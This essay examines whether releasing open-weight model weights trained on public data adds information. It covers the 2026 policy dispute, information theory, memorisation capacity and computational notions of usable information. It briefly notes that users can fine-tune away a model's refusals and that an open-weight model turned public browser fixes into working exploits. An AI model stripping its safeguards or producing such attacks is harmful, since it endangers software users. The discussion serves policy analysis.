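# Does releasing model weights trained only on public data add new information?

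## What the question asks and what model weights are

An AI model's weights are the numbers set by training. Some people argue that a model trained only on public data cannot reveal anything new, because its weights are a summary of that data, and a summary cannot contain more than its source. If so, publishing the weights gives nobody knowledge they could not already get, and the fear that a release will spread dangerous knowledge is misplaced. Otherwise, a developer using only public data can still add to what people know or can do.

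The argument concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. "Public data" means material that anyone could lawfully obtain when the developer collected it. This excludes pirated novels, for example, even if they are easy to find online.

### How text becomes weights

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rare word or a punctuation mark. Each token has a number in a fixed list, so the model can process text as numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model produces a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Repeating these steps can produce whole essays and computer programs.

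The weights determine those probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, where a weight is the strength of the connection between two units. Roughly, each unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and sends the result on. A file of weights is a very long list of numbers, with nothing in it that looks like a sentence. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives a figure of 3 trillion weights for one Chinese open-weight model, which would fill about three terabytes at one byte each.

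Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. The weights begin as random numbers. Training software runs a stretch of text through the network and looks up the probability p that the network gave to the token that really came next. The penalty for that prediction is

penalty = −log₂ p

so a probability of one quarter costs 2 bits, one half costs 1 bit, and certainty costs nothing. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction of change that would have made the penalty smaller, and the software moves each weight a little that way. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. For a leading model, as Bengio and colleagues report, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

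People call weights a summary because of this procedure. Training stores a fact in the weights only to the extent that the fact helps predict text, so a fact repeated on thousands of pages is usually easy to extract, while one that appeared once on an obscure page may have left almost no trace. *Untangling AI Openness*, a law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, describes weights as storing what training has taught the model as "compressed knowledge". Training also stores the patterns of proofs and programs in the same numbers, because those patterns help predict the next line of a proof or program.

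After pretraining, a model is good at continuing text but not necessarily at answering questions. Post-training is further training that makes it useful. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also have people rate its outputs, then adjust the weights to favour the outputs people prefer. In fields such as mathematics and coding, where software can check an answer, they let the model attempt problems and reward the attempts that pass. Since January 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone. The 3-trillion-number model that Franzen describes, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released three months earlier.

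Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers do it during post-training, but anyone who holds the weights can do it too, for example to make the model better at medical notes or a minority language, or to undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

### What a download allows

A person with every document used to train a model has the exact wording, with sources and dates, but has to find the right pages, understand them and fit them together. A person with only the model's weights can ask questions in ordinary language, ask again when the answer is unclear, and have the model translate, write code or draft a plan. They can also apply the model to material that did not exist when training ended, such as last week's laboratory results. However, weights do not reliably reproduce the documents, and a model can produce a false statement as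 fluently as a true one, so the documents are better for checking a quotation.

Much of this is also possible with a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights and lets people use it only through a website or programming interface. Downloading the weights gives users more control. According to AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, they can run the model privately, without sending data back to its provider, adapt it to a particular task, and pay only for the computing. The same control lets them remove safeguards. Bengio and colleagues warn that motivated users can fine-tune away a model's refusals, that developers cannot easily monitor use on other people's machines, and that no one can recall the weights after release. Deleting the weights from a hosting site does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

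Masnick (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that people can run the smaller models on their own computers but need a cloud set-up for the larger ones. A download seldom includes the training data. Nobel and colleagues describe how the French company Mistral released the weights of its Mistral 7B model but declined to share details of the datasets behind it, citing competition. Outsiders therefore often cannot check whether a model was trained only on public data.

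### Three questions in one word

The word "information" covers at least three separate questions here:

1. Do the weights contain facts that are absent from the data?
2. Do the weights make facts easier to obtain?
3. Do the weights let people do things they could not do before?

These questions can have different answers even when no AI is involved. A telephone directory re-sorted by number instead of by name contains no entry that the original lacked, so the answer to question 1 is no. Yet someone with an unknown number can now find its owner in seconds, where before they would have had to read through the whole directory. Whether that counts as a new ability or just a faster way to do something already possible depends on whether anyone would really have read the whole directory.

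A similar case from software security has more at stake. Code for a security fix to the Firefox browser can be public before the update reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026, on its page *Open-weight models*, that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, and a fix gives strong clues to the hole it closes, so the weights did not need to contain any secret about Firefox. A skilled attacker could presumably have developed the attacks from the fixes by hand, but the model changed the price. Epoch AI's result does not show whether someone without that skill could now do the same, because AI researchers ran the work.

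A person can therefore answer no to question 1 and yes to the other two without contradiction. Inferring "the release gives nobody anything new" from "the weights contain nothing new" requires a further premise, and much of the disagreement is about whether a good one exists.

### The dispute in 2026

The question became pressing in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. US officials talked of sanctions against Chinese laboratories, and reports suggested that some were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the 25 original signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Nvidia. Google and OpenAI,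 which mostly sell access to closed models, signed within days. By 3 August Microsoft's copy listed more than 270 organisations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, never signed.

The signatories argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Their case does not depend on the claim that weights contain nothing new. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can control a model after its release. Their main security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

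Three days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, stronger one), and compulsory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter about who gains from wide access, doubting that it must favour defenders. He was worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence against it would take years.

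Neither side convinced everyone. Masnick, who writes about technology policy, argued that Anthropic opposed a ban in name while asking for limits on much of what makes open models good. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, found the statement ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Amodei had endorsed only harmless ones. Amodei proposes testing models before release, but the statement does not specify what should happen to an open model that fails. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that a chip seller such as Nvidia gains from every additional model people run, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue from models that only they can provide. OpenAI still signed, so commercial interest does not perfectly predict the positions.

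Signatories who want defenders to have the models and a chief executive who fears attackers having them both assume that the answer to question 3 is yes. The claim that weights add nothing would undercut these hopes and fears equally.

Open-weight models still trail closed ones, but only by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. A closed model had reached 337 points 93 days earlier. For the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the lag was 177 days. The lag also varies with the measure. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its own general index in the first part of 2026,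 and in October it estimated six to seven months for hacking ability. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag behind the true frontier is longer. If the pattern holds, open-weight models will match today's best publicly available closed models within months.

### Four positions

According to the no-new-information argument, weights computed from public data add nothing to what the public already has. The strongest form of the argument is based on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot make it more informative about the world. One reply is that computation makes information usable. If a conclusion was impractical to extract from the data, it was never really available, and training can make it so. Another reply is that the premise about the data is wrong, because real models are trained on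 more than public text, including human ratings and the results of graded attempts. The remaining position is that a release should be judged by its effects rather than by how much information it adds, and above all by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing tools and sources already allow.

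## The case that weights add nothing to public data

Most people who hold this view argue for it without mathematics, as Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did in a January 2024 interview with TIME. When the interviewer suggested that open models might help people who would misuse them, LeCun said a new report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had found that current systems did not make it easier to come up with recipes for bioweapons. He said this was because the systems train on public data and more or less repeat it, "which means you can get it from Google". He did not extend this to future systems, which he called "a different story".

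By 2026 LeCun allowed another exception. In a keynote at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he described language models as good at storing knowledge and repeating it on request, but granted that in coding and mathematics they can invent new things "a little bit", partly because a computer can check the result. He also likened limits on access to AI to limits on the printing press. He repeated the comparison in Paris in June, adding that the press had made people smarter (TechCentral.ie, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the remark about Google. A press adds nothing to the text it prints, so if the comparison is a good one, a machine that only repeats things can still change what a great many people know.

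Critics of warnings about AI and biological weapons make a similar but more cautious argument. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* grants that language models may give non-experts easier access to dangerous knowledge, but adds that "much, if not all" of it is already available to anyone good at searching the internet. In *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn proposes a "Principle of Substitution", under which people who want to ban open-weight models need evidence that a model can provide information that people cannot easily get elsewhere. 1a3orn writes that there is no point in stopping a model from explaining gunpowder when an encyclopedia explains it too. A researcher from one of the criticised studies replied in the comments that models matter less as stores of facts than as "cheap domain experts". NTIA, a US government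 agency, found that models of the time offered no advantage over internet sources for making biological weapons, though it made an exception for future models, especially those trained on confidential data. Some laws similarly exempt information that is already public.

These people make a claim about what a person can easily find. None of them appeals to a theorem, and no theorem about information could establish that claim. The mathematical version ignores ease and holds that, for someone who already has all the training data, the weights cannot contain anything new about the world, however large or capable the model. This claim is much broader, and it is true under the right assumptions.

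### Measuring information with a coin

Suppose someone hides a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. Let θ (theta) stand for which kind it is. More generally, θ can be any fact about the world a reader might want to learn, such as whether a compound is poisonous.

The entropy of θ, written H(θ), measures how uncertain the reader is. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the definition that Claude Shannon published in 1948:

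H(θ) = the sum, over all possible values of θ, of p × log₂(1/p)

where p is the probability of each value. The hidden coin has two possible values with probability one half each, so its entropy is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. If the reader were already 99% sure that the coin was two-headed, the entropy would be only about 0.08 bits, because finding out would rarely come as a surprise. The quantity log₂(1/p) is the same as the penalty −log₂ p that drives pretraining. Entropy is therefore also the average penalty for a predictor whose probabilities are exactly right.

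Mutual information is the amount by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. If D is some data about the coin, then

I(θ; D) = H(θ) − H(θ | D)

where H(θ | D) is the average uncertainty left over once the reader has seen D. Let D be a single toss. Tails settles the matter, since a two-headed coin cannot land tails. Heads raises the probability of a two-headed coin from one half to two thirds, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. Heads comes up three quarters of the time, so the average left over is 0.69 bits, and the toss is worth 0.31 bits. By the same method, two tosses are worth 0.55 bits.

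A reader might instead get only a summary of the two tosses. The number of tails gives 0.55 bits of information, as much as the full record, because the order of the tosses doesn't matter. The result of the first toss gives 0.31 bits. No summary can give more than the 0.55 bits in the full record.

Grünwald and Vitányi point out that these measures take no account of meaning. A page of random letters has more entropy than a page of instructions, and a bit that settles whether a coin is fair counts the same as one that settles whether a virus spreads through the air. Because a few bits could be enough to matter, a claim that weights add only a few would give little reassurance, and the no-new-information argument needs them to add none.

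### The data processing inequality

The argument pictures training as a chain:

world (θ) → data (D) → weights (W)

The arrows mean that the world affects the weights only through the data. Once the data are fixed, the probability of ending up with any particular set of weights is the same whatever the world is like. The data processing inequality states that in any such chain

I(θ; W) ≤ I(θ; D)

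so the weights are at most as informative about the world as the data were.

The proof is short. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a set of lecture notes, derives it from the chain rule for information: what two things reveal together is what one reveals alone plus what the other adds to it. The rule applies in either order:

I(θ; D, W) = I(θ; D) + I(θ; W | D)

I(θ; D, W) = I(θ; W) + I(θ; D | W)

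The term I(θ; W | D) is the information that the weights add for someone who already has the data. In the chain above it is zero, because with the data fixed the weights no longer depend on the world. Both lines have the same left-hand side, so the right-hand sides are equal, and rearranging them gives

I(θ; W) = I(θ; D) − I(θ; D | W)

Further evidence cannot increase uncertainty on average, so the last term is never negative, and the inequality follows. The last term is also the information lost in training, which is what someone with only the weights could still learn from the data. For a reader who knows only the first of the two tosses, this term is 0.55 − 0.31 = 0.24 bits.

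On its own, however, the inequality is not quite what the argument needs, since it only compares amounts. A cookery book and a car manual might contain the same amount of information, and a person who owned one would still learn a lot from the other. What rules out new facts in the weights is the step inside the proof:

I(θ; W | D) = 0

We can write training as W = f(D, R), where f is the training program and R is all the random numbers it uses, for instance to set the starting weights and shuffle the text. For someone who already has D, only R can still vary. If R has nothing to do with θ, each possible set of weights is as likely if the compound is poisonous as if it is harmless, so seeing the weights gives that person no reason to change their mind. This is true of every set of weights that training could produce, as well as on average.

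R must be unrelated to θ even for someone who knows D, which is a stronger condition than being unrelated to θ by itself. In an example from the MIT notes, θ and R are two separate coin tosses, and D records only whether they match. Neither D nor R alone reveals anything about θ, but together they reveal it completely, just as a coded message and its secret key together reveal the original text. If a developer trained a model using such a key, its weights could add information for people who already had all the public data. Fresh random numbers that the developer draws after collecting the data don't cause this problem.

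The result also applies to the model's later output. An answer depends only on the weights, the user's question and perhaps more random numbers, so a person who has the data and the question learns nothing about θ from the answer. If the question includes last week's laboratory results, the answer may well depend on them, but the user already had those results.

### The version without probabilities

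Shannon's definitions need probabilities, and it is not obvious what they should be here. There is only one internet, and it is not a random draw from a collection of possible internets. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov raised this difficulty in the 1960s. He wrote that probabilities might suit a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that it was unclear how to apply them to the information in a novel.

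His alternative measures the information in a single object. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K(x), is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it and then stops. A million random digits have a complexity close to their length, because no program much shorter than the list of digits can output them. The first million digits of π have a very low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. The conditional version, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input.

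For weights, the bound is almost immediate. Anyone who has the data can regenerate the weights by running the training program with the same random numbers, so

K(W | D) ≤ length of the training program + length of the random numbers + a small constant

In practice, software can produce the random numbers from a seed of a few digits. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, and the training program takes up a megabyte. The file of weights is 14 gigabytes, but its complexity for someone with the data is about a megabyte at most, so more than 99.99% of the file is redundant for them.

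Grünwald and Vitányi also prove a counterpart of the data processing inequality, which they credit to Leonid Levin. Processing data with a program can increase the data's information about any other object by at most the program's length plus a constant. Random numbers might add information by luck, but the probability of gaining d bits this way shrinks in proportion to 2⁻ᵈ, which is roughly one in a billion for 30 bits.

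This version is slightly weaker than Shannon's because it allows the weights to add information up to the length of the training program, and a one-megabyte program could hold a long book. If an engineer typed an unpublished recipe into the training code, the weights might well contain the recipe, and the bound would still hold. The argument therefore has to assume that the program is generic, which it normally is, or count the program as part of the data.

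Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. A program that finishes in a second and one that runs for months on thousands of chips count equally if they are the same length.

### How much text the weights can hold

The argument so far does not require the weights to be smaller than the data, since even a perfect copy would add nothing. But the comparison with a summary suggests that something is lost. The writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known image of this loss in a 2023 New Yorker essay, where he called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail, and the software that displays it fills the gaps with something plausible. Chiang asked what use a blurry copy is to people who still have the original. His question resembles the no-new-information argument, although the essay is about the quality of the copy and does not use the theorem.

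The sizes support the comparison. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model can store by training small models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information and no pattern to learn. The more probability a trained model gives a sequence, the fewer bits are needed to write that sequence down with the model's help, and the number of bits saved is the amount memorised. As the researchers added sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

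At that rate, 7 billion weights would hold about 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes. This is an extrapolation, because the models in this experiment had at most about 20 million weights. At around four characters per token, 4 trillion tokens of English text come to 16 terabytes, about 5,000 times as much as the weights would hold.

That ratio overstates how much information the text contains, because ordinary writing is repetitive and can be compressed. Even replacing each token with its number in the model's list saves space. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) allows 15 bits per token, enough to pick one from a list of 32,000. Zip software shrinks English text to roughly a third of its size, and compressors built on large language models get nearer a tenth. The table shows the effect of compression, and its last column uses the whole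 14-gigabyte file instead of the estimated 3 gigabytes.

| How the 4 trillion tokens are stored | Size | Ratio to estimated capacity | Ratio to the whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 16 TB | 5,000 to 1 | 1,100 to 1 |
| Token numbers, 15 bits each | 7.5 TB | 2,400 to 1 | 540 to 1 |
| Zip compression, to about a third | 5.3 TB | 1,700 to 1 | 380 to 1 |
| Strong compression, to about a tenth | 1.6 TB | 500 to 1 | 110 to 1 |

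Estimates of capacity have varied since. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8, using random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits or more for adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a finished model. At these rates, a model with 7 billion weights would hold between 0.7 and 3.5 gigabytes.

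Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, think that such estimates may be far too low. They looked for the smallest model that could perfectly learn a list of random facts after seeing each one up to 40,000 times. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the necessary width of the model (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity grew exponentially with width. They attribute the lower estimates to too little training and poorly tuned settings. But they count the table of token representations separately from the other weights, and in their experiments that table grows with the list of facts. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain would remain if all the weights in an ordinary model were counted.

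The dispute does not affect the conclusion about loss. A 14-gigabyte file cannot hold more than 14 gigabytes of random facts, whatever the training method, and Morris and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for memorisation. Even using the most favourable figure in the last column, the text is over a hundred times too big to fit in the weights.

The model has not necessarily lost 99% of the knowledge in the text, because many of the missing bits concern wording, such as which of several phrasings an author chose. When Morris and colleagues switched from random sequences to real text, their models memorised individual passages until their capacity was nearly full, then relied increasingly on patterns that many passages share. With enough training text, a model was no better at completing passages it had trained on than passages it had never seen.

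Famous passages are different because the training text repeats them so often. Franceschelli and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights on "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence Noam Chomsky invented as an example of grammatical nonsense. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 0.2, against 0.003 for "red". Each later word had a probability above 0.9. General knowledge of English would not make that sentence likely, so the model must have stored it.

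A lossy copy can also contain things that were never in the original. A model that has kept the usual form of a citation but not the details may produce a convincing reference to a paper that does not exist. The reference is new text but not new information about the world, and a person with the full data could search for the paper and fail to find it.

### What the proof assumes

Web Directions' *The Problem with "Mathematically Proven" Claims About LLMs* complains that headlines about AI theorems spread without the theorems' assumptions. In one of its examples, a blogger presented a preprint by Hector Zenil as proof that AI cannot improve itself, but Zenil's proof covers only models that train on their own output without enough fresh data. The argument that weights add no new information could easily be misreported in the same way, because the theorem behind it is sound and "mathematics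 proves that weights add nothing" is a good headline.

The proof assumes that information from the world reaches the weights only through D. This assumption fails in post-training, where human ratings and graded attempts also bring in information from the world. A defender of the argument could restore the theorem by adding the ratings and grades to D, but D would then include data that the public does not have.

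The proof also assumes a reader who holds all of D. Take someone who saw only the first of the two coin tosses. "The number of tails in both" is computed entirely from the record, yet it is worth 0.24 bits to this person, because it lets them work out the second toss. In general, if a reader holds only a part D′ of the data, then

I(θ; W | D′) ≤ I(θ; D | D′)

so the weights can be worth as much to them as the part they are missing. Every actual reader is missing nearly all of it. LeCun told TIME that a person would need 170,000 years to read the text that goes into a large language model. Developers often keep their datasets private, as Mistral did, and web pages disappear. If a page was public when the developer collected it and its owner has since deleted it, the weights may preserve something that people can no longer look up. The defender can reply that each fact was public, even if nobody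 had all of them. That is true, but it is the informal argument again, and it depends on how easily someone could find the right page.

Finally, the proof assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. The probabilities in Shannon's formulas are those of someone who has already drawn every conclusion the data support, and Kolmogorov's measure puts no limit on how long a program can run. In an argument about self-improvement, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, accept that both the data processing inequality and Levin's results apply to language models. But they treat these results as a limit on what any procedure could extract, and treat what a procedure with finite resources can reach as a separate question. By the standard of the proof, a conclusion that follows from published data counts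 as known from the day of publication, even if nobody has drawn it and drawing it would take a million years. By the same standard, the re-sorted telephone directory adds nothing for anyone who has the original.

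## The case that computation adds usable information

Suppose someone picks two different two-digit primes at random and publishes only their product, 8,633. There are 21 two-digit primes and so 210 possible pairs, which means that before seeing the product, a reader has log₂ 210, or about 7.7, bits of uncertainty about which pair was picked. Only 89 and 97 fit, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each whole number corresponds to exactly one collection of prime factors. The product therefore provides all 7.7 bits, and publishing the factors afterwards adds zero bits.

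Finding the factors of 8,633 is trivial. Someone who divides it by each prime in turn reaches 89 on the twenty-fourth try. RSA-250 is also a product of two primes, but it has 250 digits. RSA Laboratories published it as a challenge in 1991, and Fabrice Boudot and five colleagues announced its factors in February 2020, after about 2,700 core-years of computing, equivalent to 27,000 processor cores running for five weeks. These factors, too, added zero bits to what was public, since the number already determined them. But nobody had known them for 29 years, and anyone can now check them with one multiplication.

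In RSA encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using a published number that is the product of two primes, but reading the message requires those primes or something equally hard to find. Publishing the primes would add no information in Shannon's sense, but it would expose every message encrypted with that number.

So the data processing inequality can hold even when a computed answer changes what people know and can do. One reply to the no-new-information argument is that weights relate to public data roughly as the factors of RSA-250 relate to that number. Several researchers have tried to define what a computation adds in such cases.

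### Why mathematical truths have no entropy

In the example with 210 pairs, someone made a random choice, so there was something to be uncertain about. Most mathematical questions aren't like that. Let θ be the answer to "Is 8,633 prime?" The answer is no in every possible world, so its probability is 1 and its entropy is

H(θ) = 1 × log₂ 1 = 0

No data can reduce an uncertainty of zero, so I(θ; D) is 0 for any data, I(θ; W) is 0 for any weights, and the data processing inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0.

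That is true, but it doesn't support the no-new-information argument. By this measure, a textbook, a correct proof of a famous conjecture and a page of mistakes all contain zero bits about mathematics. Anyone who concludes that a model's proof adds no information must also conclude that the mathematics library the model trained on contained none.

A defender might answer that mathematicians have degrees of belief. Someone who is 90% sure of an unproved conjecture has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. But that person has not drawn every conclusion that follows from the axioms, and the theorem is about a reader who has. If we let the reader be uncertain about what follows from the axioms, processing can reduce that uncertainty, and the inequality no longer applies.

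The same goes for some questions outside pure mathematics. A published program's code determines which inputs crash it, although finding such an input may take months. But the published data may not be enough to tell whether an untested compound is poisonous.

### The work a message saves

In a 1988 essay, *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity*, the physicist Charles Bennett suggested instead that the value of a message lies in the work its sender has probably done and its receiver need not repeat. His example was an astronomical table giving the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, which might fit on a page, but it spares its owner the calculation. A long record of coin tosses contains far more information than the table but saves nobody any work.

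Bennett called this quality logical depth. Roughly, an object is deep if every short program that outputs it takes a long time to run:

depth of x = the shortest running time of any program that outputs x and is at most s bits longer than K(x)

K(x) is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, and s is an adjustable margin. Without a limit on program length, every object would be shallow, because a program could contain a copy of the object and print it. A sequence of coin tosses is shallow because the shortest program just prints it. A million zeros are shallow because a short program produces them quickly. Bennett explained the focus on short programs in the blog post *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012). If the shortest program is the most plausible explanation of an object, its running time reflects how long the object's history must have been.

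Elsewhere Bennett distinguished a system that is merely capable of complex behaviour from one in which the behaviour has occurred. This distinction, which Kolmogorov complexity does not capture, applies well to AI training. A disk holding the training data and the training program can be used to produce the model, but the weights don't exist until someone runs the program.

Producing a large model's weights takes a lot of computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts the training of Meta's Llama 3, the version with 70 billion weights, at about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need about 800 years to do that. Running the finished model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, or a third of a second on the same chip. Someone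 who had all the training text and the training program, but not the weights, would need about 800 years on that chip to get the same answer. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and developers have since released much larger models.

Still, those 800 years are the time it takes to make the weights, and a download may save any particular person far less. Someone who wants the boiling point of ethanol, for example, could look it up instead of asking the model. RSA-250 is a clean example because nobody had a way to find the factors with less computation. For weights, the saving depends on the question and on what else the person could have done. Also, nobody knows whether the usual training method is the fastest short method for producing the weights, so 800 years is not strictly their depth.

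Particle physics has a closer match to the astronomical table. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich report in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) that fully simulating one particle collision in a detector takes 1 to 10 seconds, and that an analysis may need 1 to 10 billion simulations, which would take one processor between about 30 and 3,000 years. Models trained on simulated collisions can produce new ones 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Their weights add nothing for someone with the simulator and unlimited time, but they can make an analysis feasible for a research group. The physicists also warn that an inaccurate fast model could lead to false discoveries, so some of the time saved goes to checking. Factors are unusual because checking them takes almost no work.

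### Information for a reader with limits

Depth measures work in units of time. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, kept Shannon's unit, the bit, and changed the reader. They describe a reader by a set V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. Each method f takes some evidence x, or no evidence at all (written ∅), and assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y, the thing the reader wants to know. The reader's uncertainty is the average penalty of the best available method:

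H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any method f in V achieves

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the method gives to the true value y. This is the same penalty that drives pretraining. Usable information is the amount by which the evidence lowers it:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible method, the result is ordinary mutual information.

The main example is encryption. Suppose someone intercepts RSA-encrypted messages and knows the public key. With unlimited computing power, that person could decrypt the messages and re-encrypt them, so by Shannon's measure the encrypted and plain versions are equally informative about anything the messages concern.

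Now let V contain only methods for analysing ordinary language, and let Y be whether a message orders an attack or a retreat, with equal probability. Without evidence, the best method gives each possibility a probability of one half and pays 1 bit. The encrypted text looks like gibberish to all these methods, so the penalty stays at 1 bit. After decryption, suppose the best method gives the true answer a probability of 0.95 every time, for a penalty of 0.07 bits. Then

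I_V(encrypted text→Y) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

I_V(decrypted text→Y) = 1 − 0.07 = 0.93 bits

The figures are invented, but the inequality between the two lines comes from Xu and colleagues. Decryption is a form of processing, and it raised the usable information from nothing to nearly the maximum, though it could not have raised the mutual information.

The definition also fits factoring. If someone multiplies two random 125-digit primes, each prime carries about 400 bits of uncertainty. The product removes all of that uncertainty for a reader with unlimited computing power, but almost none for a reader limited to known methods and an hour on a laptop. The second reader learns the rest when someone publishes the factors. Usable information also depends on direction, since the same reader can multiply the primes instantly.

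Xu and colleagues also prove that evidence unrelated to Y contains no usable information about Y, whatever methods the reader uses. For example, no amount of training on public text will reveal how a coin landed in a locked room if nothing in the text depends on the toss.

When we apply the definition to weights, it is hard to decide what to put in V. Suppose V contains every program that a certain computer can run in a minute. If the computer can run the finished model in that time, the model is already in V, and the reader counts as able to use it before anyone has trained it. Releasing the weights would then add nothing. The same problem arises for a single number such as RSA-250, because V includes a very fast program that just prints its factors. Finzi and colleagues make the general criticism that Xu's limits cover the time needed to run a method but not the time needed to find it.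 For a sensible answer about a release, V has to contain only the methods that a reader could realistically find, and deciding which those are requires facts about people.

### Structure and apparent randomness

Finzi and colleagues deal with this by penalizing the length of the method and setting a single time limit for training and running it. A program that contains finished weights then receives a large penalty because it is long, and a program that trains the weights from scratch may exceed the time limit.

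Their measure starts from a way of sending data in two parts. The sender first transmits a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data, then the data itself in a code based on those probabilities, so that likely data need fewer bits. The expected total is

total length = |P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. Among all programs that run within the time limit T, the sender uses the one with the smallest total. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, short for "epistemic complexity", and stands for the structure that a reader with that much time can find. The second part is the time-bounded entropy, which stands for whatever still looks random to that reader.

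For a million coin tosses, the best program is tiny because it only has to give each bit an even chance of being 0 or 1, but the second part takes a million bits. For the sequence 010101…, both parts are tiny. For English text, a long program can reduce the total length, because a sender who describes spelling, grammar and common facts once can save bits on every page.

Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers use neural networks. Their quick estimate adds up, over all of training, how much worse each prediction was than the finished model's would have been. A stricter method takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives an answer several times smaller, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in the same order. The researchers also derive a formula for very large models from published measurements of how language models improve with more data. For a trillion tokens of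 text, it gives roughly 11 gigabytes of structure and 330 gigabytes of apparent randomness. The formula relies on the quick method, so the 11-gigabyte figure is probably too high.

The firmest result in the paper concerns pseudorandom generators. These are programs that stretch a short random seed of k bits into n bits that no fast program can tell apart from coin tosses ("fast" meaning that running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). For a reader limited to fast programs, Finzi and colleagues prove that

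apparent randomness of the output ≥ n − 2 − nε

structure of the output ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant and ε is the tiny advantage that a fast program might have in spotting the difference. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, as modern cryptography does. To picture the result, take a seed of 256 bits and an output of a million. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines everything, but to the limited reader it looks like nearly a million bits.

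This is a rigorous case of deterministic processing that increases information for a limited reader. But it is a poor model of what people hope or fear from AI, because the added information is all pseudorandom noise, which teaches nobody anything. The corresponding theorem about structure is much weaker. Under a similar assumption, it shows that some data exist whose structure grows at least in proportion to log n, which for a trillion bits means some multiple of 40 bits, but the proof does not identify an example. The claim that computation can create a lot of useful structure therefore rests on examples and experiments.

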